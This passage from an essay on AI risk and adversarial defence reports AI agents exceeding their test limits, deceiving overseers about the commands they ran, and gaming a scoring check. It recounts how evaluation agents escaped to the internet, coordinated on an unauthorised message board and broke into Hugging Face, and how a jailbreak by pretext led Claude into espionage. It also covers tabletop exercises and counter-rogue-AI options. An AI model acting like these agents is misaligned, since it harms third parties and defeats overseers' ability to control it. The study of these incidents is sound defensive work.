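Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He says that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that increases the danger but hardly any that reduces it, so their societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real people interpret what is happening to them and act on it, perhaps even before the technology arrives, just as depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it. He therefore expects the fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval, possibly before AI itself does.

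This is a good criticism of anyone who thinks gradual disempowerment is inevitable. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, though their answer is mostly about why resistance would fail. Jedlička writes that the future could branch, reverse or change suddenly, and some of those branches could be violent. He doesn't promise that opposition would make things better. His argument gives reason to think it is less likely that people will lose power smoothly, but it doesn't show that they would keep control.

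In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more optimistic reason to expect a response. They argue that putting a technology to use takes much longer than inventing it. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, and they expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes can kill people. That would give courts, regulators and companies time to adjust. They also expect much of human work to become directing and checking AI, because a business can't make money from a system it can't control.

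They point to self-driving cars, where the more careful companies have done better. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit and dragged a pedestrian after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. This is the opposite of what happens to Sabien's investment firms. California required a permit, the accident happened in public, and people could see whose car it was.

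Narayanan and Kapoor say that if AI is a normal technology, we should worry more about slow harms such as the concentration of power and the erosion of trust. Their confidence depends mainly on the pace of adoption. Many companies can start using a new model on the day of its release because they already have the computers and software, whereas factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric power. But rewriting laws and learning to trust a machine with surgery may take as long as ever.

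Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, consider what people could do with that time. They think it will become harder to control which AI systems exist, since training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. The computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. So they ask how society can reduce the harm from AI systems already in use. It can prevent dangerous uses, keep a dangerous use from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards.

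They apply this to the loss of control to AI decision-makers. Governments could ban AI from making certain decisions until it had passed trials like those for new medicines, require a human to approve the most important decisions, and protect employees who report problems. If an AI in a senior position turned out to be harmful, a regulator could remove it, much as competition authorities break up harmful arrangements between companies.

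A rule requiring every investment firm to check its trades would also help the careful firm, because the careless one would lose its advantage. But the person checking might approve everything because the AI is usually right, and firms might move to a country without the rule. Such a rule would be even harder to apply to armies, because no authority can force them all to check.

Bernardi and colleagues present these measures as examples and don't claim that they would work. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the danger, and that AI often causes harm much less directly than smoking does. They also worry about harms that become permanent if nobody deals with them soon enough. If a ministry hands its work to AI over fifteen years, it is hard to say when the response should have started, because the handover lacks the clear beginning that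 an attack has.

### When nobody organises against the harm

People fought Cruise because they had a victim and a company to blame. Leaded petrol shows what can happen when people have neither. Companies began selling it in 1923, and doctors warned about it within two years, after several workers had died making it. Drivers liked it because their engines ran better. The lead harmed children's brains gradually, and no parent could identify the car responsible. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021.

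Responsibility for an AI's decisions could be even harder to assign. If a bank's AI turns someone down for a loan, the bank can say that the decision followed from the data, and the developer can say that the bank chose how to use the model. Neither may know exactly why the AI rejected the application. If thousands of institutions each hand a few decisions to AI, no single institution has taken control away from anybody.

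When a harm comes with a benefit, the people who would have to organise against it may not want to. Sabien's hospital patients are glad to be alive. Each might agree that humanity depends too much on AI and still want their own doctor to use it, and one patient's choice would make almost no difference to the overall danger.

Knowing about the danger doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that each of 100 companies gains 10 by putting AI in charge of its operations, but that each switch imposes an expected loss of 1 on each of the 100 companies, including the one that switches. A company then gains 9 by switching, whatever the others do. If they all switch, each gains 10 and loses 100, leaving it 90 worse off. Every manager could understand this and still switch. The companies need an enforceable agreement, but those that expect to gain from delaying it have a reason to lobby against it.

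The harms may also fall on people who already have little power. If an American company replaces its call-centre workers in the Philippines with AI, those workers can't vote in American elections, and customers may notice only a shorter wait on the phone. If the first people to lose their jobs are scattered or poor, the rest of the country may treat the losses as a welfare problem. By the time AI replaces lawyers and civil servants, who know how to organise and have friends in government, the companies that sell it may be much richer and harder to oppose.

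Leaded petrol may be too hopeful a comparison. Governments responded to it extremely slowly, but they could still ban it after a hundred years because it hadn't weakened their ability to do so. A government that had let AI run its ministries for even twenty years might need the AI's help to write and enforce a ban on it.

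## What happened when AI agents ran into real defenders?

Since 2025, AI agents have broken into real organisations with security staff. These cases give some direct evidence about premise 2, the claim that AI is weaker against opponents who adapt. How much we can learn from each case depends on whether anyone was defending, whether they noticed the agent, how long they took to act, what stopped it, and how much harm it had done by then.

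### Spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by some Claude users, who were spying on companies and governments, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work by itself. The group got Claude to help by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

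A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and warned the victims. Most of the targets kept the group out, but we can't tell whether this took alert security staff or just standard security measures. Claude also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, which hampered the spies without any effort from the defenders.

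The campaign ended because the company supplying the group's AI was monitoring its use and could cut off access. A group that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers would have no supplier to ban it. Human spies also chose the targets and made the most important decisions, so the campaign provides little evidence about how Claude would have performed against the defenders without human help.

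The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes a second case with a human in charge, in which one person used two AI tools against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in February 2026, after recovering some of the attacker's materials. The entry is a weak source because it is anonymous, but if it is right, one person did work that used to need a team.

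### A weekend at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its unreleased models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and began looking for material about their exercises at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations.

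The agents first extracted secret information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July (all times are in UTC). They ran their first command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single program to having administrator access in several parts of the network. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after they first extracted information.

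Hugging Face did have defenders. The company uses language models to sort through security data, and these flagged the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the software didn't rate the alert as serious enough to call anyone in, as the security company Anzenna points out in *The agent was cheating on a test*. Hugging Face hasn't published the time of the alert, so we don't know how many hours it lost to this mistake. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

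The formula for racing the response shows how much those hours could matter. If the agents needed 13 hours to gain broad access and defenders took an average of 58 hours to respond to attacks like this one, the agents would finish first e^(−13/58), or about 80%, of the time. If the average response took four hours, they would finish first only about 4% of the time. One attack is a poor basis for an average, but the comparison suggests that waking someone up on Saturday would have helped more than almost any technical improvement.

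It is less clear what ended the attack. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), states that the last action came after the security team cut network access. But the attack had already slowed. Investigators recovered 7,677 actions from Saturday, 3,892 from Sunday and 1,130 from Monday. Many of the agents' test runs had stopped early on Sunday, for reasons that outside investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack, but it might have ended without their intervention.

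The agents did little harm compared with the access they gained. They ran code on 41 of the programs that process users' datasets, collected many of Hugging Face's passwords and copied four private collections of source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected to the exercises. Hugging Face also found no unauthorised changes to the software it publishes.

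### Which defences held?

Anzenna reports that a filter on outside addresses blocked the agents' first approach, so they tried another. The company's cloud permissions let the agents view its servers but not change them, and its main database refused their connections. Anzenna concludes that the defences that worked made an action impossible, while those that failed depended on someone or something noticing what was happening.

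In the terms used earlier, some of the locks were strong, others were open, and no human guard was paying attention. Anzenna thinks the locks held and the guards failed, but its own list of failures doesn't quite support this. Two of the worst were bad locks. The company had reused one password in several places, with administrator rights in all of them, and the agents could simply read another.

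Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. The failures didn't matter much, because each one took an agent almost no effort and gave the defenders another event to sort through. SANS, which trains security staff, notes that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. It recommends that defenders scatter fake passwords and fake systems around their networks, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An agent that tries a fake password reveals itself at once. If this works, it would give defenders a practical way to exploit the weakness that premise 2 describes.

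### OpenAI's own alarms

The agents also attacked OpenAI, whose staff had several chances to stop them before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up without permission, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server that supplied them with software. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. They probably found the alarm easy to dismiss because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

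The agents kept going until 4 July, when they overloaded the server and crashed it. Staff found the break-in the next day and took the server offline, eight days after the first alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

The next events were the closest these incidents came to a contest between agents and people who adapted to them. OpenAI's staff cancelled the passwords the agents had been using, blocked the routes they had taken, and limited the requests they could make. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and a few early attempts to get past it failed. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The new defences had lasted 47 hours, of which no more than about a day came after the tests resumed. By that afternoon,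 the agents also had a new message board.

This counts against the idea that agents become helpless once their opponents change tactics. But the staff had changed the defences only once, nobody was watching to see how the agents would attack the new ones, and security leaders didn't yet realise that the agents were working together. The agents may also have had an unfair advantage, since OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the earlier message board and the internet access were available.

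On 19 July, agents from a different model found secret keys that the earlier agents had stored in a part of the server anyone could read, and used them to regain administrator access. Because the agents were passing lessons and tools to one another, each attempt could be more likely to succeed than the last, unlike in the earlier calculations of repeated attempts, where only the defenders learned.

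OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 that day, and the timings that follow show how a race between agents and an alert company can go:

| Time on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alarm |
| 14:43 | Agents have used stolen passwords to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of the machine beneath the server |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
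| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned exercise |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the tests |

The response took five and a half hours, which was quick compared with the previous two months but still gave an agent time to finish its exercise with three minutes to spare. Staff then shut the agents out within about a day. They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and blocked the test completely.

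### Whose agents were they?

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI had attacked it, but not whose AI it was. The next day, OpenAI asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because the attacker had stolen them, so the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident.

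Identifying the attacker took nine days from the first leak, even though it was running on the computers of a company that wanted to find out. An AI trying to hide its origins would presumably be harder to trace. This makes Sable's three years of undetected crime a little more believable. However, Hugging Face noticed within days that it was dealing with an AI, which nobody in Sable's story does. A mistaken identification could also have been dangerous. Schneier thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

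### An opponent who did not exist

To find out why the agents did this, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

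Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the secret code that proved an exercise was solved. They could have submitted it and passed, but they believed the scoring program would check the record of their work, detect that they hadn't solved the exercise, and disqualify them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI seems never to have set up such a check.

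The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat an opponent who wasn't there. They tried to replace the software they were meant to attack, alter the records of their own work, and learn how the scoring program worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to understand the scoring.

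This is fairly good evidence for premise 2. Hundreds of agents shared a false belief about what the other side would do, and working together didn't correct it, which is the problem of shared blind spots described earlier. The agents were excellent at the technical work but poor at judging their opponent. Their poor judgement made them more dangerous, because agents with a more accurate view of the scoring would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

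The agents also showed some ability to deceive their human supervisors. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues checked, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These deceptions were all small, but they matter because reading such records is one of the main ways people can catch an AI misbehaving.

The investigation found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, although Forlini suggested in July that the models may not have seen what they were doing as cheating. At least one agent refused. The LessWrong version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, includes the reasoning of that agent, which suspected another agent of trying to reach hidden records and called this malicious.

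### Open doors and a careful maintainer

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had tests go wrong. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anyone can add a package to such a library without human review, so the model didn't have to get past a reviewer.

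An agent that sends code to an existing open-source project usually has to get past a human guard, the maintainer, who reads what a stranger has sent and decides whether to trust it. During a set of 122 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. The two cases involve similar kinds of harm, and the outcome seems to have depended on whether a person was in the way. That is only one rejection, though, and a maintainer who receives hundreds of contributions a week may read them less carefully.

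Two other cases are much harder to interpret. In September 2026, Google confirmed breaches in May that involved AI agents. The Australian government received a report the same month that in June an agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. These dates show how long disclosure took, but the defenders may have noticed at once and kept quiet, or noticed nothing for months.

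### A simulated network without guards

Laboratory tests give cleaner numbers but leave out the defenders. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time with so few attempts.

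The Institute pointed out that the network had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. The test therefore measures how well the model gets past security measures when nobody responds to the attack. As a rough estimate, if a security team had a 1% chance of catching and removing the agent at each of the 32 steps, the later version's success rate would fall from 60% to about 43%. With a 5% chance at each step, it would fall to about 12%.

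Neither figure is a forecast, because the right percentage depends on the security team. At Hugging Face, no one responded on the first day, so the chance of being caught then was close to zero however many alarms the agents set off. A more realistic test would include a security team that could change passwords and disconnect machines during the attack, some attacks at weekends, and further attempts by the agent after the team had responded. The last condition matters most for premise 2, because a single attempt doesn't show whether the agent can cope with defenders who have learned from the first one.

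### How often did an agent beat someone who was alert?

The table treats the two periods at OpenAI separately, because staff responded differently in each.

| Case | Did anyone notice and try to stop it? | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying with Claude, 2025 | Yes, Anthropic did | About ten days to investigate and ban the accounts | A few successful intrusions among about 30 targets |
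| Mexican government, disclosed February 2026 | Not clear | Campaign lasted about seven weeks | One person attacked nine targets |
| Anthropic's faulty evaluations, from April 2026 | Not clear | At least three months from the first to disclosure | Three organisations breached, harmful package ran on 15 systems |
| Google, May 2026 | The dates don't show this | About four months until confirmation | Breaches |
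| Medicare portal, June 2026 | The dates don't show this | About three months until the report | An agent gained access |
| OpenAI's software server, 26 June to 8 July 2026 | Staff noticed within a day but acted only after an outage | Eight days from alarm to shutdown | Agents got round the new defences in 47 hours |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026 | Software noticed, and staff acted later | About 58 hours from first leak to last action | Stolen passwords and source code, five customer datasets accessed |
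| OpenAI's network, 19 to 20 July 2026 | Yes | Five and a half hours from alarm to first action | Staff shut the agents out |
| UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs | Yes, a maintainer did | Before accepting the code | The maintainer rejected it |

People knew about an agent and tried to stop it in five of these cases, and they succeeded in four. Anthropic banned the spies, Hugging Face cut off the attack, OpenAI ended the tests on 19 July, and the maintainer rejected the code. The agents succeeded only against OpenAI's rebuilt server. Dividing the events differently would change these numbers slightly, but the agents did most of their damage while nobody was trying to stop them.

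The agents usually lost once people fought back, but this is weaker evidence for the adversarial bound than it first appears, because three of the four human victories consisted of switching something off. The defenders could do this without outwitting the agents because they controlled the accounts, the network or the computers on which the models ran. They would lose the most useful of these controls against an AI that ran on its own hardware, and Karnofsky's argument about a hidden "headquarters" concerns this case.

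The agents also had no reason to do serious damage. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it requested only a simulation of the result. The cloud permissions would have stopped much of the damage anyway. Still, an agent that wanted to destroy data and had administrator access elsewhere in the network could surely have done more harm in 58 hours than this one did. It would also have been easier to notice, because a company soon finds out when its website stops working but can overlook an intruder copying files on a Saturday.

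Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that were involved. Anthropic reported on the misuse of its own product, and OpenAI's account of how its staff responded is the only detailed one. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, but they did not investigate the response. They focused on 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, though they admit the AI analysis was often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any important removals. A commenter on the LessWrong version blames OpenAI for these terms and wants investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash.

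There are many more incidents than the table includes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens at all the major AI companies. The attacks we hear about are also a biased sample, because defenders who stop an agent know it was there, while those who lose to one may never find out. Suppose agents and alert defenders each win half of their contests, and every defender win becomes public but only one in five agent wins does. Defenders would then appear to win 83% of the time, which is about what the table shows.

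## How well could governments and companies organise a response?

When people stopped AI agents in 2025 and 2026, they mostly did it by switching off something they already controlled. This would be much harder for a government if agents had spread to machines owned by thousands of companies. Officials would have to find out what was attacking them, agree that it was an emergency and decide what to turn off before anyone could begin adapting to the AI. No government has had to do this yet, so most of the evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers and talk through a simulated crisis.

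### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

Girven, a RAND researcher, counts 52 exercises that RAND ran on advanced AI in about a year, using nine scenarios, and says the aim is to prepare for a crisis, not to predict one. The most relevant scenario is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, which began in spring 2025.

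Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Fifty people took part, playing members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth run were current or former government principals or staff, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

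Participants first learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew their goals.

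### Whom to blame

In all four runs, the participants' plans depended on who they thought was responsible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise fast enough to keep China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly work closely with China while preparing to fight it.

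Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that it is a rogue AI and a 20% chance that it is terrorists. If they act on the most likely explanation, there is a 50% chance that they will wrongly threaten a country whose help they need. But waiting is dangerous too. If the number of infected machines doubles every day, a week's delay leaves 128 times as many. The defenders' uncertainty is enough to make them hesitate or turn on each other, which helps the AI even if it hasn't outwitted anyone.

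A week may even be optimistic, since Hugging Face and OpenAI took nine days to trace the July attack.

Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense regardless of who was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the chaos.

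### Turning off the right machines

Participants in every run wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which robots and control systems were in use across the country, or which were most at risk. When they tried to list the infrastructure to disconnect first, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would also need the cooperation of the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of each machine, because an AI that controlled the software could ignore a command to stop.

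A targeted shutdown is difficult even with good information. Suppose, for illustration, that agents have infected 10,000 of a country's million robots and drones, and that officials have a test that detects 90% of infected machines and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. Turning off every flagged machine would stop 9,000 infected machines and 49,500 healthy ones, but leave 1,000 infected machines running. If the infection still doubled every day, it would be back to 10,000 machines in less than four days. Officials would have to keep testing, and the agents could learn to pass the test.

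Turning off every machine would avoid the problem of detection, but some machines pump water and deliver food. Participants knew that their emergency measures would do serious economic damage, and asked for estimates that nobody could give. In two runs they also discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that could be dangerous, and others replied that this might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

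By the second half, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted backups for essential services and a plan written before the crisis. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet systems that any plan would rely on.

### Other crises, similar gaps

Three other accounts describe exercises built around different emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises about an engineered virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers exercises in which senior European officials managed a cyber crisis. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, published in the newsletter The Real AI, is a participant's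 account of an exercise in Washington based on the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Exercise | Participants | Crisis | What gave them most trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift, published April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and other experts, in ten runs | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to make similar weapons | They lacked early warning, and ranked better disease surveillance as their most urgent need |
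| European exercises, published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three runs, in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes freely available | They couldn't agree on when the attacks became a national crisis, and they depended on the developer for information |
| *AI 2027* exercise in Washington | AI experts and current or former officials, among others | An AI openly goes rogue, and people shut down AI around the world | The shutdown took months, and the AI survived on a few computers |

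In the virus scenario, nobody releases the virus on purpose, so at first there is no opponent to identify. Participants still had to decide whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Better disease surveillance would help in either case and in a natural pandemic, so a government could justify paying for it without first settling any argument about AI.

In the European exercises, participants had trouble opposing the harm partly because their own government had backed the company whose model the criminals used. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. Officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they relied on the developer, which had good reason to play it down. According to Girven, American participants in a scenario where a company claims to have built artificial general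 intelligence also lacked a credible way to check such claims.

In the second half of the European scenario, the officials lost most of their leverage. They could press one company to restrict its model, but once an equally capable model was freely available, no single company could withdraw it.

These officials wanted to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had already found that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and that governments and other organisations had no common framework for responding. An incident in June 2026 shows why this matters. OpenAI's staff dismissed an alarm about agents that had actually broken into a server.

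### Unplugging the servers and still losing

In the Washington exercise, people did almost everything sceptics say they would do. It was obvious that the AI had gone rogue, and countries cooperated to unplug the servers. But this took a few months, and by then a superintelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The participants largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to regain power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

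This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the participants judged that they had lost without playing out the AI's recovery. The result therefore depends on what they already believed about superintelligence. The account is also one person's recollection, given about a year later. An AI confined to a few computers could run only very few copies of itself. It might still wait, but that would give people years to look for it.

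The newsletter's author points out that the participants made a more instructive mistake by switching off the other AIs as well, including any that might have been able to compete with the rogue one, and acting as if they had plenty of time to build safer systems. They could have kept some AIs running, but in that story they couldn't be sure which ones to trust. The author also worries that humans might have to let those AIs direct the whole fight at superhuman speed, giving up control to one AI to defeat another.

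### What the exercises leave out

All of these exercises test how people respond to a given crisis, not whether an AI could cause it. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers tell participants that the agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Nobody has to show how the agents got past each company's security staff, where they found enough computing power, or why no one noticed them sooner. The adversarial bound is about these contested steps, and the scenario assumes that the AI has already succeeded at them.

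The organisers also wrote the second half of the exercise before the first half began, so participants' decisions in the first half could not slow the agents down. An exercise would be more informative if one team played the AI, another defended real or simulated networks, and either side could fail. Researchers could then see how often events reach the point where Robot Insurgency begins.

The exercises are better evidence of how prepared people are than of how likely the scenario is. Experienced officials couldn't say which machines to turn off or whom to call in each company. But a two-hour exercise may make a government look more helpless than it would be, since officials in a real emergency would have thousands of staff to find the answers.

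### Could anyone remove an AI that had already spread?

At the end of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to strike back at the agents and discussed weapons as extreme as electromagnetic pulses. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) works out what such measures would involve. It considers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could use quickly and alone. Vermeer complained to Vox that people propose "wild options" as if they were viable.

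One such option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and electronics below. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would make the pulse ten times weaker, and data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

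Nobody could know in advance how much equipment the explosions would disable. They might ruin the electricity grid that people needed to keep fighting, while the AI restored itself from backups. They would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate, and that would itself be a catastrophe.

Another option is to shut down the internet to stop copies of the AI from spreading or coordinating. The American government could try to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that data should take, but it would need to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably foreign. It would have a better chance with the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine are based in the United States. If all these servers shut down, most lookups would probably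 fail after a day, once the copies stored on other computers had expired.

Shutting down the domain name system might hurt the defenders more than the AI, because a capable AI could use numerical addresses and people rely on names far more than software does. Physically cutting connections would be harder for the AI to get around, but the world has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the most important cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping it. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

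Vermeer also considers fighting the AI with other programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the AI needed. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter could have whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power machine by machine. But a hunter under tight human control may be too limited to win, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks such tools are somewhat more promising than the other options, but nobody knows whether they would work.

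He concludes that prevention matters most and that countries should plan together before a crisis, because cooperation would give them better options. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which are much less disruptive. Hugging Face and OpenAI both used some kind of local measure to stop their agents in July. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that people could remove an AI that had spread around the world, but it has little bearing on whether they could stop it before then.

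### Pauses that lasted weeks

The real incidents of 2026 were much milder than those in the exercises, and companies responded first. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks in August it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

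OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access during training, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

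A company that pauses only briefly has still adapted in the way that the adversarial bound predicts if it finds the weakness, repairs it and tests the repair. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but they had not verified this.

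OpenAI is also trying to respond faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company's staff took five and a half hours to act on an alarm in July, and that it now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The system would include an AI that monitors other AIs' written reasoning. Such procedures could work at machine speed, but only on computers that OpenAI controls, and large AI systems run on too many machines to be switched off at a single point.

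The longer a company pauses while its rivals keep working, the more of its lead it loses. A two-week pause uses up about a quarter of a two-month lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed this problem on 12 September in a public appeal called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can coordinate the whole industry's pace alone, and ETV Bharat reported three days later that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary.

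Even without a slowdown, outside evaluators could give people more chances to stop an AI early. METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI suggest that outside evaluators notice things a company's own staff miss. Their influence depends on whether the company has to act on what they find.

### Promises between governments

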